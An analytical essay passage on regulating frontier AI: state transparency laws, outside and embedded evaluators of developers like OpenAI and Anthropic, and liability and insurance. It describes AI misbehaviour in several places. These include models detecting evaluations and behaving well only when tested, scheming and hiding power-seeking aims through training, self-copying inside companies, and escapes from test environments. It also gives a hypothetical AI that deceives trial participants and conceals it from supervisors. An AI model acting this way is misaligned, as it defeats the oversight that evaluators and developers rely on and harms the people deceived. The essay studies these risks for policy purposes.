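Defenders of the law can reply that SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower statute in place, so other employees can still report violations. That statute protects an engineer who finds that her company has ignored its framework. It helps her less if the company is following a framework she thinks is dangerously weak, because she then has no violation to report. A colleague on the safety team could report the same danger under SB 53. This gap could matter a good deal because developers write their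 own frameworks.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought the act close to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments define large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of by computing power. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, so a first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million.

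Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act draws heavily on both laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | Already in force | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with safety frameworks from 1 January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
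| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's 72-hour deadline gives officials a better chance of responding while an incident is still unfolding, although early reports will contain more guesses. A new office in the state's financial regulator can also write detailed rules, as Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. If the first reports are too vague, the office may be able to ask for more without a new statute. Large developers will share the cost of this oversight, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. In California, the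 legislature removed a provision in an earlier draft that let the attorney general adjust the definition of covered developers.

MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out that New York's final act has no whistleblower protections. The state's regulator will therefore depend more on what companies choose to tell it. Illinois protects the same kind of safety staff as California, and BillTrack50 summarises a further change to Illinois's general Whistleblower Act that forbids retaliation for good-faith reports of violations. Illinois's required annual audits will begin in 2028.

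### Small fines and the risks of candour

California's maximum fine of 1 million dollars is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer that only just qualifies as large, and 0.005 percent for one with 20 billion dollars in revenue. In the example from the first section, a two-month delay for safety work cost the developer 300 million dollars in profit. If its framework had promised that work, breaking the promise would save that amount and risk a fine of 1 million. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations, so a long breach might lead to several fines, but it would take 300 maximum fines to offset the savings.

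A lawsuit could hurt a company more than the fine, by exposing internal documents, alarming customers and helping victims seek damages. This is plausible for a company that markets itself as careful, but most of the deterrence would then come from customers and investors, who have little reason to consider harm to other people. Fines of this size may get companies to file reports on time, but they are unlikely to stop a profitable release.

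Disclosure can also hurt companies that test more. A developer that publishes a failed safety test may get bad headlines and give plaintiffs useful evidence, while a rival that ran fewer tests has less to report and looks safer. A legal duty to disclose helps because every large developer has to publish something. But SB 53 does not prescribe the tests, so a company can still avoid bad news by testing less thoroughly.

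The act gives companies some protection for being candid through its good-faith exception, its redactions and the secrecy of incident reports, but it doesn't prevent a plaintiff from using a published risk assessment in court. A company may be more honest with officials if the public cannot read its report, but then only officials can act on it. That tradeoff is reasonable if officials have the expertise to understand the reports and the power to respond.

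### Companies that write their own standards

Stanford Law School's analysis concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions", whereas managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The penalties may even encourage weak promises, because a developer can be fined for breaking its framework but not for setting a low standard in it. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague language.

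According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments made to address opponents' concerns removed SB 53's requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised its revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. Without the audits, the state has little means of verifying what developers report. The Office of Emergency Services reviews their submissions, but the law gives it no power to inspect their models or records.

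Supporters can answer that they always meant disclosure to be only part of the law. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter", and they want California to get better at evaluating models and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Published frameworks could also show lawmakers which precautions at least one company has found practical, and lawmakers could choose from these to set a minimum for every company.

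California has begun to move in that direction. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on 18 November, sets out recommendations from the state's Government Operations Agency, which consulted Hadfield and three other outside experts. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

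These are still only recommendations, but the move from disclosure towards standards took about 14 months and followed the sequence that supporters of "trust but verify" had hoped for. It is less clear that SB 53's disclosures caused the move. The governor's announcement cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The Hugging Face hack was an incident of this kind, and the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

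## The view that outsiders must be able to look inside

Much of what anyone knows about the Hugging Face hack and similar incidents comes from the companies' own voluntary reports. In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), a summary of a new California bill, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's office argues that this is a poor basis for public accountability. People who share this view accept that disclosure is useful but think it is worth little if nobody can check it, so they want outsiders to examine the companies' models, records and practices.

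Suppose a developer promises two months of safety work in its framework and then skips it. In the earlier example, skipping the work saved the developer 300 million dollars and risked a California fine of up to 1 million. If the state has a one-in-ten chance of discovering the breach, the expected fine is at most 100,000 dollars. Larger fines would help, but a company could ignore those too if it expected nobody to check.

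Careful companies also suffer when nobody can check their work, much like the owners of good used cars in Akerlof's example. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, points out that a developer could investigate its models thoroughly and still have no way to give others good reason to trust its findings. The evidence is in training records that are too sensitive to publish, but an independent assessor could read them and publish only the conclusion.

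A review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, shows what an outside review can find. Anthropic had argued in a risk report that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR found the argument inadequate. It rested partly on an internal survey about use of the model, which had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, including its own tests.

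Outsiders needed no special access to criticise a small survey, but METR also had material that the public lacked. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists evidence from an earlier review of an Anthropic report, including five passages missing from the report's public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

### What each level of access can reveal

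The shallowest form of access is to query a finished model, often through the same interface that customers use. An evaluator can find out whether the model will help with a cyberattack, how often it refuses and whether simple tricks get around its safeguards. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged tests in areas including hacking, deception and planning laboratory experiments. Across the industry, some evaluators have had no access before release, some have had less than a week and others have had more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can design their own tests and repeat the ones that go wrong.

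This kind of testing is less informative when a model can tell that it is being tested. Apollo Research calls this ability "evaluation awareness" and warns that a deceptive model could behave well for evaluators and differently after release. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, that safe models always pass, and that a test catches 80 percent of dangerous models. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to about 2 percent. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 40 percent of them, and the chance after a pass is about 6 percent. If all of them do, the chance stays at 10 percent.

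Evaluators can learn more by studying a model's internals and how the developer trained it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue that outside evaluations should examine internals because these may reveal risks that the model's answers don't. One useful source is the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, which companies often keep from customers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numerical activity inside the model represents.

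The training record covers a longer period. Apollo Research divides the study of it into three parts, each of which answers a different question:

- **Checkpoints**, the copies that a developer saves during training, reveal when a behaviour appeared. A model might at some stage write openly about gaining power, and later training might teach it to stop writing this without removing the aim. An evaluator with the earlier copy could still see it.
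- **Training data** reveal what the developer rewarded. A checkpoint may deceive people in an evaluator's test, but only the data can show whether it also did so during training and earned a reward for it. They also help to distinguish one faulty dataset, which is fairly easy to fix, from a pressure that runs through hundreds of training tasks.
- **Decision records** reveal how the developer reacted to warning signs. It might respond to alarming reasoning by training the model on nicer examples. This is sensible once, but after many rounds the company may have taught the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless.

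The last level is access to internal documents and staff. A model's danger depends partly on how the company manages it, including whether the company monitors every internal use and what happens when a monitor raises an alarm. Employees can also point out problems that evaluators hadn't thought to look for. "They tell you what you're missing," says Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

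### Why tests of the final version can come too late

In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version, shortly before its public release. By then a company may have been using the model internally for months. In that time, Apollo says, a model could, for example, start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, or corrupt the training of its successor.

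The timing argument is strong because a test cannot prevent an accident that has already happened, however models become dangerous. The case for studying old checkpoints is more speculative. It concerns "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo thinks a scheming model could evade final tests only if it chose its moments well and evaluators could not understand its reasoning. Apollo thinks scheming would probably be easier to detect during training but says it is "very uncertain", and in July it wrote that nobody had yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments.

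Apollo also has an interest in the answer, because it wants to do this work. Still, training-run assessments would be worth trying even if scheming is rare, because their records would also help investigators reconstruct ordinary accidents.

### Protecting researchers who test without permission

Most researchers will never work inside a frontier developer. They can test public models, but they may have to break the terms of service to find out whether a chatbot will give dangerous advice, because those terms forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. The company could then close their accounts or sue them. It might do so for good reasons, since a researcher's tests can look much like attempts to misuse the model.

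*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposed two protections for outside researchers. In a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting vulnerabilities. A technical safe harbour protects their accounts from suspension, for instance by letting an independent body vet researchers or hear appeals. That year OpenAI adopted part of the idea by extending its existing protection for security researchers to academic work on model safety.

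A company gives up little by offering a safe harbour, and doing so could allow far more people to look for faults. But they would have only the access that customers have, so they could not examine models that only employees can use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with some of the access that employees have. The embedding arrangements of autumn 2026 grew out of shorter exercises. In February and March, METR examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave it access to the company's most capable internal models and their raw chains of thought.

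In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't ask its examiners to leave. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four organisations, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls a pilot. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the scope of each agreement.

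| Agreement | What the evaluators examine | Main limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic's systems, with access like an employee's | Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and staff conversations need confirmation |
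| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| OpenAI and Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | The internals of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

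Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December and plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. METR can set its own priorities within the training run that OpenAI selected, and METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a later study of OpenAI's monitoring. A narrow question suits a short visit, but it also lets the company steer evaluators away from its weakest areas.

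Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that neither the organisation nor its staff will accept money from OpenAI, but that OpenAI will provide computing power, equipment and desks. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's agreement with Goodfire, an interpretability company, looks much like contract work. That doesn't make Goodfire's work less useful to OpenAI's engineers, but the public should probably not treat it as an audit.

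**Access to staff.** Apollo's evaluators can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. They cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can verify it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

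OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, subject to OpenAI's requests to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It can tell readers if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. Such disclosures at least let readers see roughly where the gaps are.

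The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because Apollo's main argument for embedding was that serious risks can arise before release. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. If it found such a risk there, it could tell OpenAI's leadership but not the public. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the unredacted findings.

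In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an evaluator publishes them. Security researchers often accept this condition because publishing a weakness too early helps attackers. The condition makes less sense when an evaluator finds that the company's safety case is poor, since that finding gives attackers little they can use.

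**Disputes and conflicts of interest.** Transluce must first raise a disagreement with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to executives and the board committee. It can also approach the committee directly. OpenAI decides whether to grant more access, and approves individual evaluators after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its protocols also provide for disclosure of conflicts and for cooling-off periods, which usually prevent evaluators from joining a company's staff soon after evaluating it.

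### The complaint that OpenAI promised more

On 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face attack alarmed the field, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman pledged that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Several safety researchers told NPR that the November programme fell far short of this. Von Arx said that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that "nobody has access to internal Slack", the messaging system staff use to discuss their work.

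OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

Both can be right about the amount of access, which is more than outsiders usually get but less than Altman promised. Transluce, which has good reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators, but notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

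It is too soon to judge OpenAI's pilot by its results, but work at Anthropic gives some reason for optimism about the method. According to NPR, a recent METR report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development prompted public concern and calls for new regulation, and a company trying to avoid attention would probably not have chosen that subject.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

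The limits on talking to staff look more serious because OpenAI has fired researchers for allegedly sharing information with METR. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by a supporter of AI whistleblowers, cites the firings as evidence that leaving AI companies to police themselves is dangerous. On this view, evaluators need to hear from people the company would rather they didn't meet, and employees who have seen colleagues fired will keep quiet.

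The company also has a reasonable case. An employer can expect staff not to pass confidential material to outsiders on their own initiative, even to outsiders it trusts with other material. If an agreement with METR let every employee share anything, OpenAI would have a strong reason not to sign it. The material might also include customers' data or details useful to a thief.

The strength of each side's case depends on what the researchers shared and whether they could safely raise it internally. California's SB 53 would give someone in this position limited help, because it doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators. A law could reduce the conflict by protecting disclosures to accredited evaluators and requiring those evaluators to keep the material secure. An employee would then not have to choose between following the company's rules and warning evaluators about a danger.

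### Making access compulsory

Apollo's July essay describes a basic weakness of voluntary access. Developers already look hard for faults that make a model less useful, and they know their own systems better than any outsider does. Outsiders are most valuable for finding faults that a company has little commercial reason to look for, which are also the faults it has least reason to pay someone to find. A company can also end a pilot if it dislikes the findings.

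Illinois was the first of the three states with frontier transparency laws to require annual outside audits, starting in 2028. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that the Illinois act also sets rules for access, record-keeping and publishing the results. An annual audit should make it harder for developers to publish a framework and ignore it. But frontier developers release models much more often than once a year, so a model could be released and retired before an audit covers it.

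California's AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and bars unregistered people or companies from offering or carrying out AI audits, but it doesn't require developers to have an audit. The law works alongside the state's scheme for independent verification organisations. Virginia has told a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system of its own. Lawmakers are setting up these systems while still learning about the pitfalls of audits, according to Johnson (2026) in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*.

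The ASSURE Act, or AB 1, would go much further. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026 as a revision of SB 53.

| | SB 53 (in force) | AB 1 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that brings a model within the law | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Large developer | More than $500 million in annual revenue | More than $100 million a year spent on frontier AI research and development |
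| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| Deadline when lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| Outside oversight | None required | Embedded evaluators assigned by the state |
| Emergency powers | None | The state could suspend a model's training, use or release |

The bill's new definition of a large developer would cover start-ups that spend heavily but have little revenue. All frontier developers would have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. The bill would also count the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026 as reportable and treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors, as a catastrophic risk.

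The state would assign the evaluators, which is the clearest difference from the autumn's private agreements. Under those agreements, OpenAI chose the four organisations, set the scope with them and approved their staff. A state-assigned evaluator would not need the company's goodwill to return the next year. The emergency powers matter too, because under the present contracts an evaluator who finds an imminent danger can warn people but cannot stop anything.

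California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supports the bill, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, reports that the speaker of the Assembly is a co-author and that some OpenAI employees have welcomed it. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it, assuming legislators fix its technical problems. SB 53 lost its own audit requirement before it became law, so support in the first week does not reliably predict what will pass. Congress could also block the bill. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a bipartisan draft federal law that would override state rules on AI model development for three years, although nobody has formally introduced it.

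### Secrets, security and a shortage of evaluators

Companies have good reason to worry about giving outsiders access. An evaluator who leaks training methods could help a rival, and one with weak computer security could help a foreign intelligence service steal a model. How to address these risks depends on the kind of secret. In its July essay, Apollo Research distinguishes information valuable only in bulk, such as training data or millions of chains of thought, from information that someone could pass on in a sentence, such as a clever algorithm.

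Secrets that consist of large amounts of data are fairly easy to protect, because evaluators can work on the developer's own computers, which limit how much can be copied out. An algorithm is harder to protect because an evaluator can remember it. For this, Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements, and observes that financial auditors, chip factories and security firms already handle secrets of comparable value. Such agreements deter people who have something to lose, but they would not stop a spy. It is therefore reasonable to vet evaluators, and a state agency could do this without letting the company exclude likely critics.

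Developers can also start with less sensitive material. Apollo suggests giving evaluators an old training run, or only the data between two checkpoints that behave very differently. An evaluator could also send its questions to the developer, which would run them on the data and return the scores. This exposes the least but requires the most trust in the developer, which controls both the data and the answers.

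Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions can train its model to pass, deliberately or by accident. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, therefore argue that outside evaluation needs "mutual privacy", which protects the evaluator's tests as well as the developer's model.

Apollo doesn't expect assessments of training runs to slow releases, because evaluators can do them while training is still under way. Tests of the final version do hold up a release, since evaluators must wait for that version to exist. A serious finding during training might also delay a release, but for good reason.

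The shortage of qualified people is the hardest objection to answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls outside assessment a relatively young field that can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it. METR is already embedded at Anthropic and has an agreement with OpenAI, which suggests that few organisations can do the work. If Illinois, California and other states all required evaluators soon, they might have to wait or accept people who could not tell a good safety case from a bad one.

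Lack of access causes part of the shortage. Evaluators cannot learn to assess training runs without seeing any, and developers hesitate to show them to people who have never assessed one. Apollo proposes that developers begin at once by running outsiders' tests on their own checkpoints, then open up more as evaluators gain experience. Specialists who work with several developers could also learn from each and spread the cost of their research. A legal duty that began with a few large companies and widened over time would give evaluators a reason to hire and train before demand peaked.

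## The view that developers should pay for the harm they cause

Evaluators are scarce partly because few people can tell whether a frontier developer has taken enough care. Supporters of liability argue that the public doesn't always need to know this. If a developer must pay for the harm its model causes, it has its own reason to weigh the cost of each precaution against the harm it would prevent and take the ones that are worth it, and a court only has to measure the damage afterwards.

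In the earlier example, the developer released its model at once because it would bear only a twentieth of the damage from an accident. If it owed the full 100 billion dollars and could pay, the two-month delay would save it twice as much as it cost, so it would wait if it had no competitors. If its engineers found a cheaper precaution that worked as well, it could switch to that without needing a rule change.

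### Care and the amount of risky activity

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell sets out the theory in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Suppose a company spends *x* on precautions, *p(x)* is the chance of an accident once it has done so, and an accident would cause harm *h*. The total expected cost to society is

x + p(x)h

and the best level of care makes this sum as small as possible.

Under strict liability, the company pays for both the precautions and the harm, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Under negligence, if the court sets the standard of reasonable care correctly, the company will meet it, since taking less care would expose it to damages and taking more would bring it no benefit. In theory, then, both rules lead to the same level of care. But to apply negligence correctly, a court has to know what each precaution costs and how much it reduces the risk,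 whereas under strict liability it only has to know the harm.

Courts would struggle with the negligence calculation for a frontier model. The law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that a victim has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and under current American law, choosing not to deploy the system doesn't count as one. But a company can still be negligent when it follows common industry practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a tugboat's owner breached the duty of care because the boat had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

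The precaution that would prevent an AI accident may not have been invented yet. Under negligence law, a company has little reason to look for it. If the company had to pay for every accident, it would gain from any new method that prevented one.

The rules also differ in how much risky activity they allow, as Shavell showed in *Strict Liability Versus Negligence* (1980). For a frontier developer, activity might mean the number of models it releases or the number of AI agents it runs. Even after the two-month delay, there is still a 0.4 percent chance of a 100-billion-dollar accident, so the expected harm is 400 million dollars. If the developer would gain 350 million dollars from the release after paying for the delay, and no one else would benefit, society would be better off without the release. A strictly liable developer that could pay the damages would drop the release because its expected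 liability would exceed its gain. Under negligence, a careful developer would go ahead because it would owe nothing if an accident happened.

Strict liability can also stop a release that society would want. Suppose the same model produced another 200 million in benefits that the developer couldn't charge for, such as discoveries that other companies build on. The release would then be worth the risk, but the developer would still drop it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, responds that governments should subsidise the useful work directly instead of letting companies impose risks on strangers. Subsidising the work is easier when officials can identify it in advance, as they often can with medical research, than when the benefits come from a general-purpose model.

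### Shavell's comparison with regulation

The alternative to making companies pay for harm is to tell them in advance which precautions to take. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983 working paper; journal version 1984) compares the two approaches on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

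One argument for liability is that a frontier developer knows far more than any official about how it trained its model and which safeguards would be cheap to add. But the developer may still be wrong about the danger. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), an article on the legal site Lawfare, warns that the companies most eager to release models may be the ones that most underestimate the risk. The threat of damages can't do much to make a company guard against an accident it is sure won't happen.

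A strong objection to liability is that a developer may be unable to pay for a very large accident. A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the full damages a court could award. When its assets *y* are smaller than the harm *h*, it minimises x + p(x)y under strict liability and usually takes too little care. Suppose the developer in the example has assets of 20 billion dollars, including the 5 billion of business it would lose anyway, and is strictly liable for all the damage. Waiting reduces its expected loss by 0.6 percent of 20 billion, or 120 million, but costs 300 million, so it releases at once. Doubling the damages a court could award would not change its decision.

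Negligence does slightly better here, because a developer that waits pays no damages. Counting damages alone, waiting would save it 1 percent of 20 billion, or 200 million. A developer with a little over 30 billion in assets would wait under negligence, but it would need more than 50 billion to do so under strict liability. This assumes that a court would recognise the delay as reasonable care.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on the kind of harm. Investigators may be able to trace a large hack to one developer's agents, but van der Merwe and colleagues note that a victim of bank login theft may never learn that AI was involved. If victims win damages in only one case out of four, Shavell proposes multiplying the damages by four so that the developer's expected payment equals the harm. That could work for moderate losses, but it makes awards for large losses even harder to pay.

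Liability has an advantage in administrative cost because nobody needs to go to court until harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to keep inspecting companies that never cause an accident. The saving may be modest for frontier AI, where there are few developers to inspect and a single trial could require years of expert evidence.

Liability looks well suited to ordinary AI accidents when victims can identify the developer and it can pay, but it is poorly suited to catastrophes. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that combining liability with regulation is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and companies may escape lawsuits or be unable to pay.

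### Compulsory insurance

A government can put more money at stake by requiring the developer to buy insurance. Suppose the developer has to buy cover for 40 billion dollars of damages beyond its own 20 billion. Waiting then reduces the expected loss by 0.6 percent of 60 billion, or 360 million, which is more than the 300 million that waiting costs. The developer bears the insurer's share of the risk through its premium. In the table, the premium equals the insurer's expected payout, with nothing added for profit or overheads.

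| | Release at once | Wait two months |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss of the developer's own assets | $200 million | $80 million |
| Premium for $40 billion of cover | $400 million | $160 million |
| Profit lost by waiting | none | $300 million |
| Total expected cost | $600 million | $540 million |

The developer waits only because waiting lowers its premium. If the insurer couldn't tell whether the developer had waited and charged 400 million either way, waiting would bring the developer's total cost to 780 million, so it would release at once. The developer would wait only if the insurer cut the premium by more than 180 million, which is three-quarters of the true fall in the insurer's expected payout.

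Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can reduce care when insurers can't observe precautions. If the premium were fixed and the policy also covered damages that the developer would otherwise pay from its own assets, the developer would have even less reason to wait. He notes that banning liability insurance can therefore sometimes make companies more careful.

Insurers lack much of the information they would need. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that they can't see which models their customers run or whether the safety controls those customers describe exist. An insurer of a frontier developer might need access similar to an embedded evaluator's. Trout (2026), who works for a company that helps to insure AI risks, is more hopeful in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He argues that insurers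 can stress-test AI systems cheaply, and that even crude premiums based on a developer's size and scale of deployment would discourage excessive activity. However, such premiums would not reward the two-month delay.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, has republished Weil's AI Frontiers essay, which argues for compulsory insurance and criticises letting developers choose their own verifiers. Weil mainly argues that insurers risk their own capital on their judgments. After an accident, a lenient verifier may lose its reputation or its licence, but a lenient insurer also has to pay the claim. Developers would still look for cheap policies, and an insurer that ignored a 1 percent risk could profit for years, so regulators would have to ensure that insurers held enough capital.

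Weil wants the amount of insurance a developer must carry to increase with its model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy the model without either buying this insurance or showing that it had enough capital of its own. This would give insurers nearly the power of a licensing authority. They would use that power well only if developers faced the threat of lawsuits, because an insurer that never expects a claim has no reason to charge for risk. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say that insurance without liability probably won't work.

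A developer could undermine the requirement by buying cover from a captive, an insurance subsidiary it owns. Insurers might also refuse to offer enough cover, and Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy as much as they need. He favours a mutual, an insurer the developers would own together, because no single company would control it. If the developers didn't form one, he thinks the government could require cover and make insurers provide it through a shared pool.

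### Damages for near misses

Even 60 billion dollars would not cover the worst accidents, and some could leave no working court to award damages. Weil wants courts to make developers pay for these risks earlier, by awarding punitive damages on top of compensation in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer 100,000 dollars of harm, so compensation comes to 10 million dollars. A court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing 1 trillion dollars. The expected cost of that risk is 2 billion dollars, which would be split among the participants, giving each another 20 million.

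That is 200 times the compensation, and American courts are reluctant to allow such high multiples. The courts also generally require malice or recklessness, and Weil says there is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. He thinks state courts have the power to change these rules, but that change through legislation is more likely.

The jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't occur. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk depends, at least implicitly, on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed. This is a fair reply to people who would rely on regulators, but it doesn't make the estimate reliable. If one expert put the risk at 0.2 percent and another at 0.02 percent, their figures for punitive damages would differ by $1.8 billion.

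The right award also depends on how often near misses reach court. If only one in ten deployments as risky as this one led to a successful lawsuit, a developer facing a $2 billion award would expect to pay an average of $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Shavell's rule of multiplying damages when injurers often escape liability would raise the award to $20 billion, which is everything the developer in the main example owns. Near-miss damages would then be limited by what the developer can pay, which is the problem they were meant to avoid.

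Weil accepts that his method would work badly if developers expected few near misses. The hacks by AI agents in 2026 suggest that warning signs do come before some kinds of failure. A harder problem is that a developer might prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely, for instance by training agents not to commit petty fraud while leaving more dangerous tendencies in place. Weil would therefore give heavy weight to how much precautions against the smaller harm also reduce the larger risk. This would improve developers' incentives, but the jury would have to estimate that reduction too.

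### The case for keeping liability secondary

Van der Merwe and colleagues would use tort law to fill gaps until regulators set rules and to reinforce those rules afterwards. Besides the problems of payment and proof, they note that courts develop the law slowly because they must wait for cases and most claims settle. Harms such as election interference may not give anyone an injury to sue over. Negligence claims, like disclosure rules, can also discourage a company from testing its models thoroughly. Strict liability would weaken the incentive to avoid testing.

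Supporters of this view still want to keep lawsuits alongside regulation. Companies would find it harder to influence courts in many states than a single agency, and a court can judge a new kind of accident without waiting for an agency to update its rules. A company that breaks a safety rule would risk damages as well as a fine.

Weil thinks this overestimates regulators. They have to set precautions before an accident, with less information than a court would have later, and they can't require safety methods that nobody has discovered. But he also calls his insurance requirement "a bit of a hybrid" with regulation, which narrows the disagreement. Weil's argument is more persuasive for harms that a developer could afford to compensate, but the Lawfare position seems stronger for catastrophic risk, because liability alone can't make a developer weigh losses beyond what it can pay.

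### The law in Europe and the United States

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

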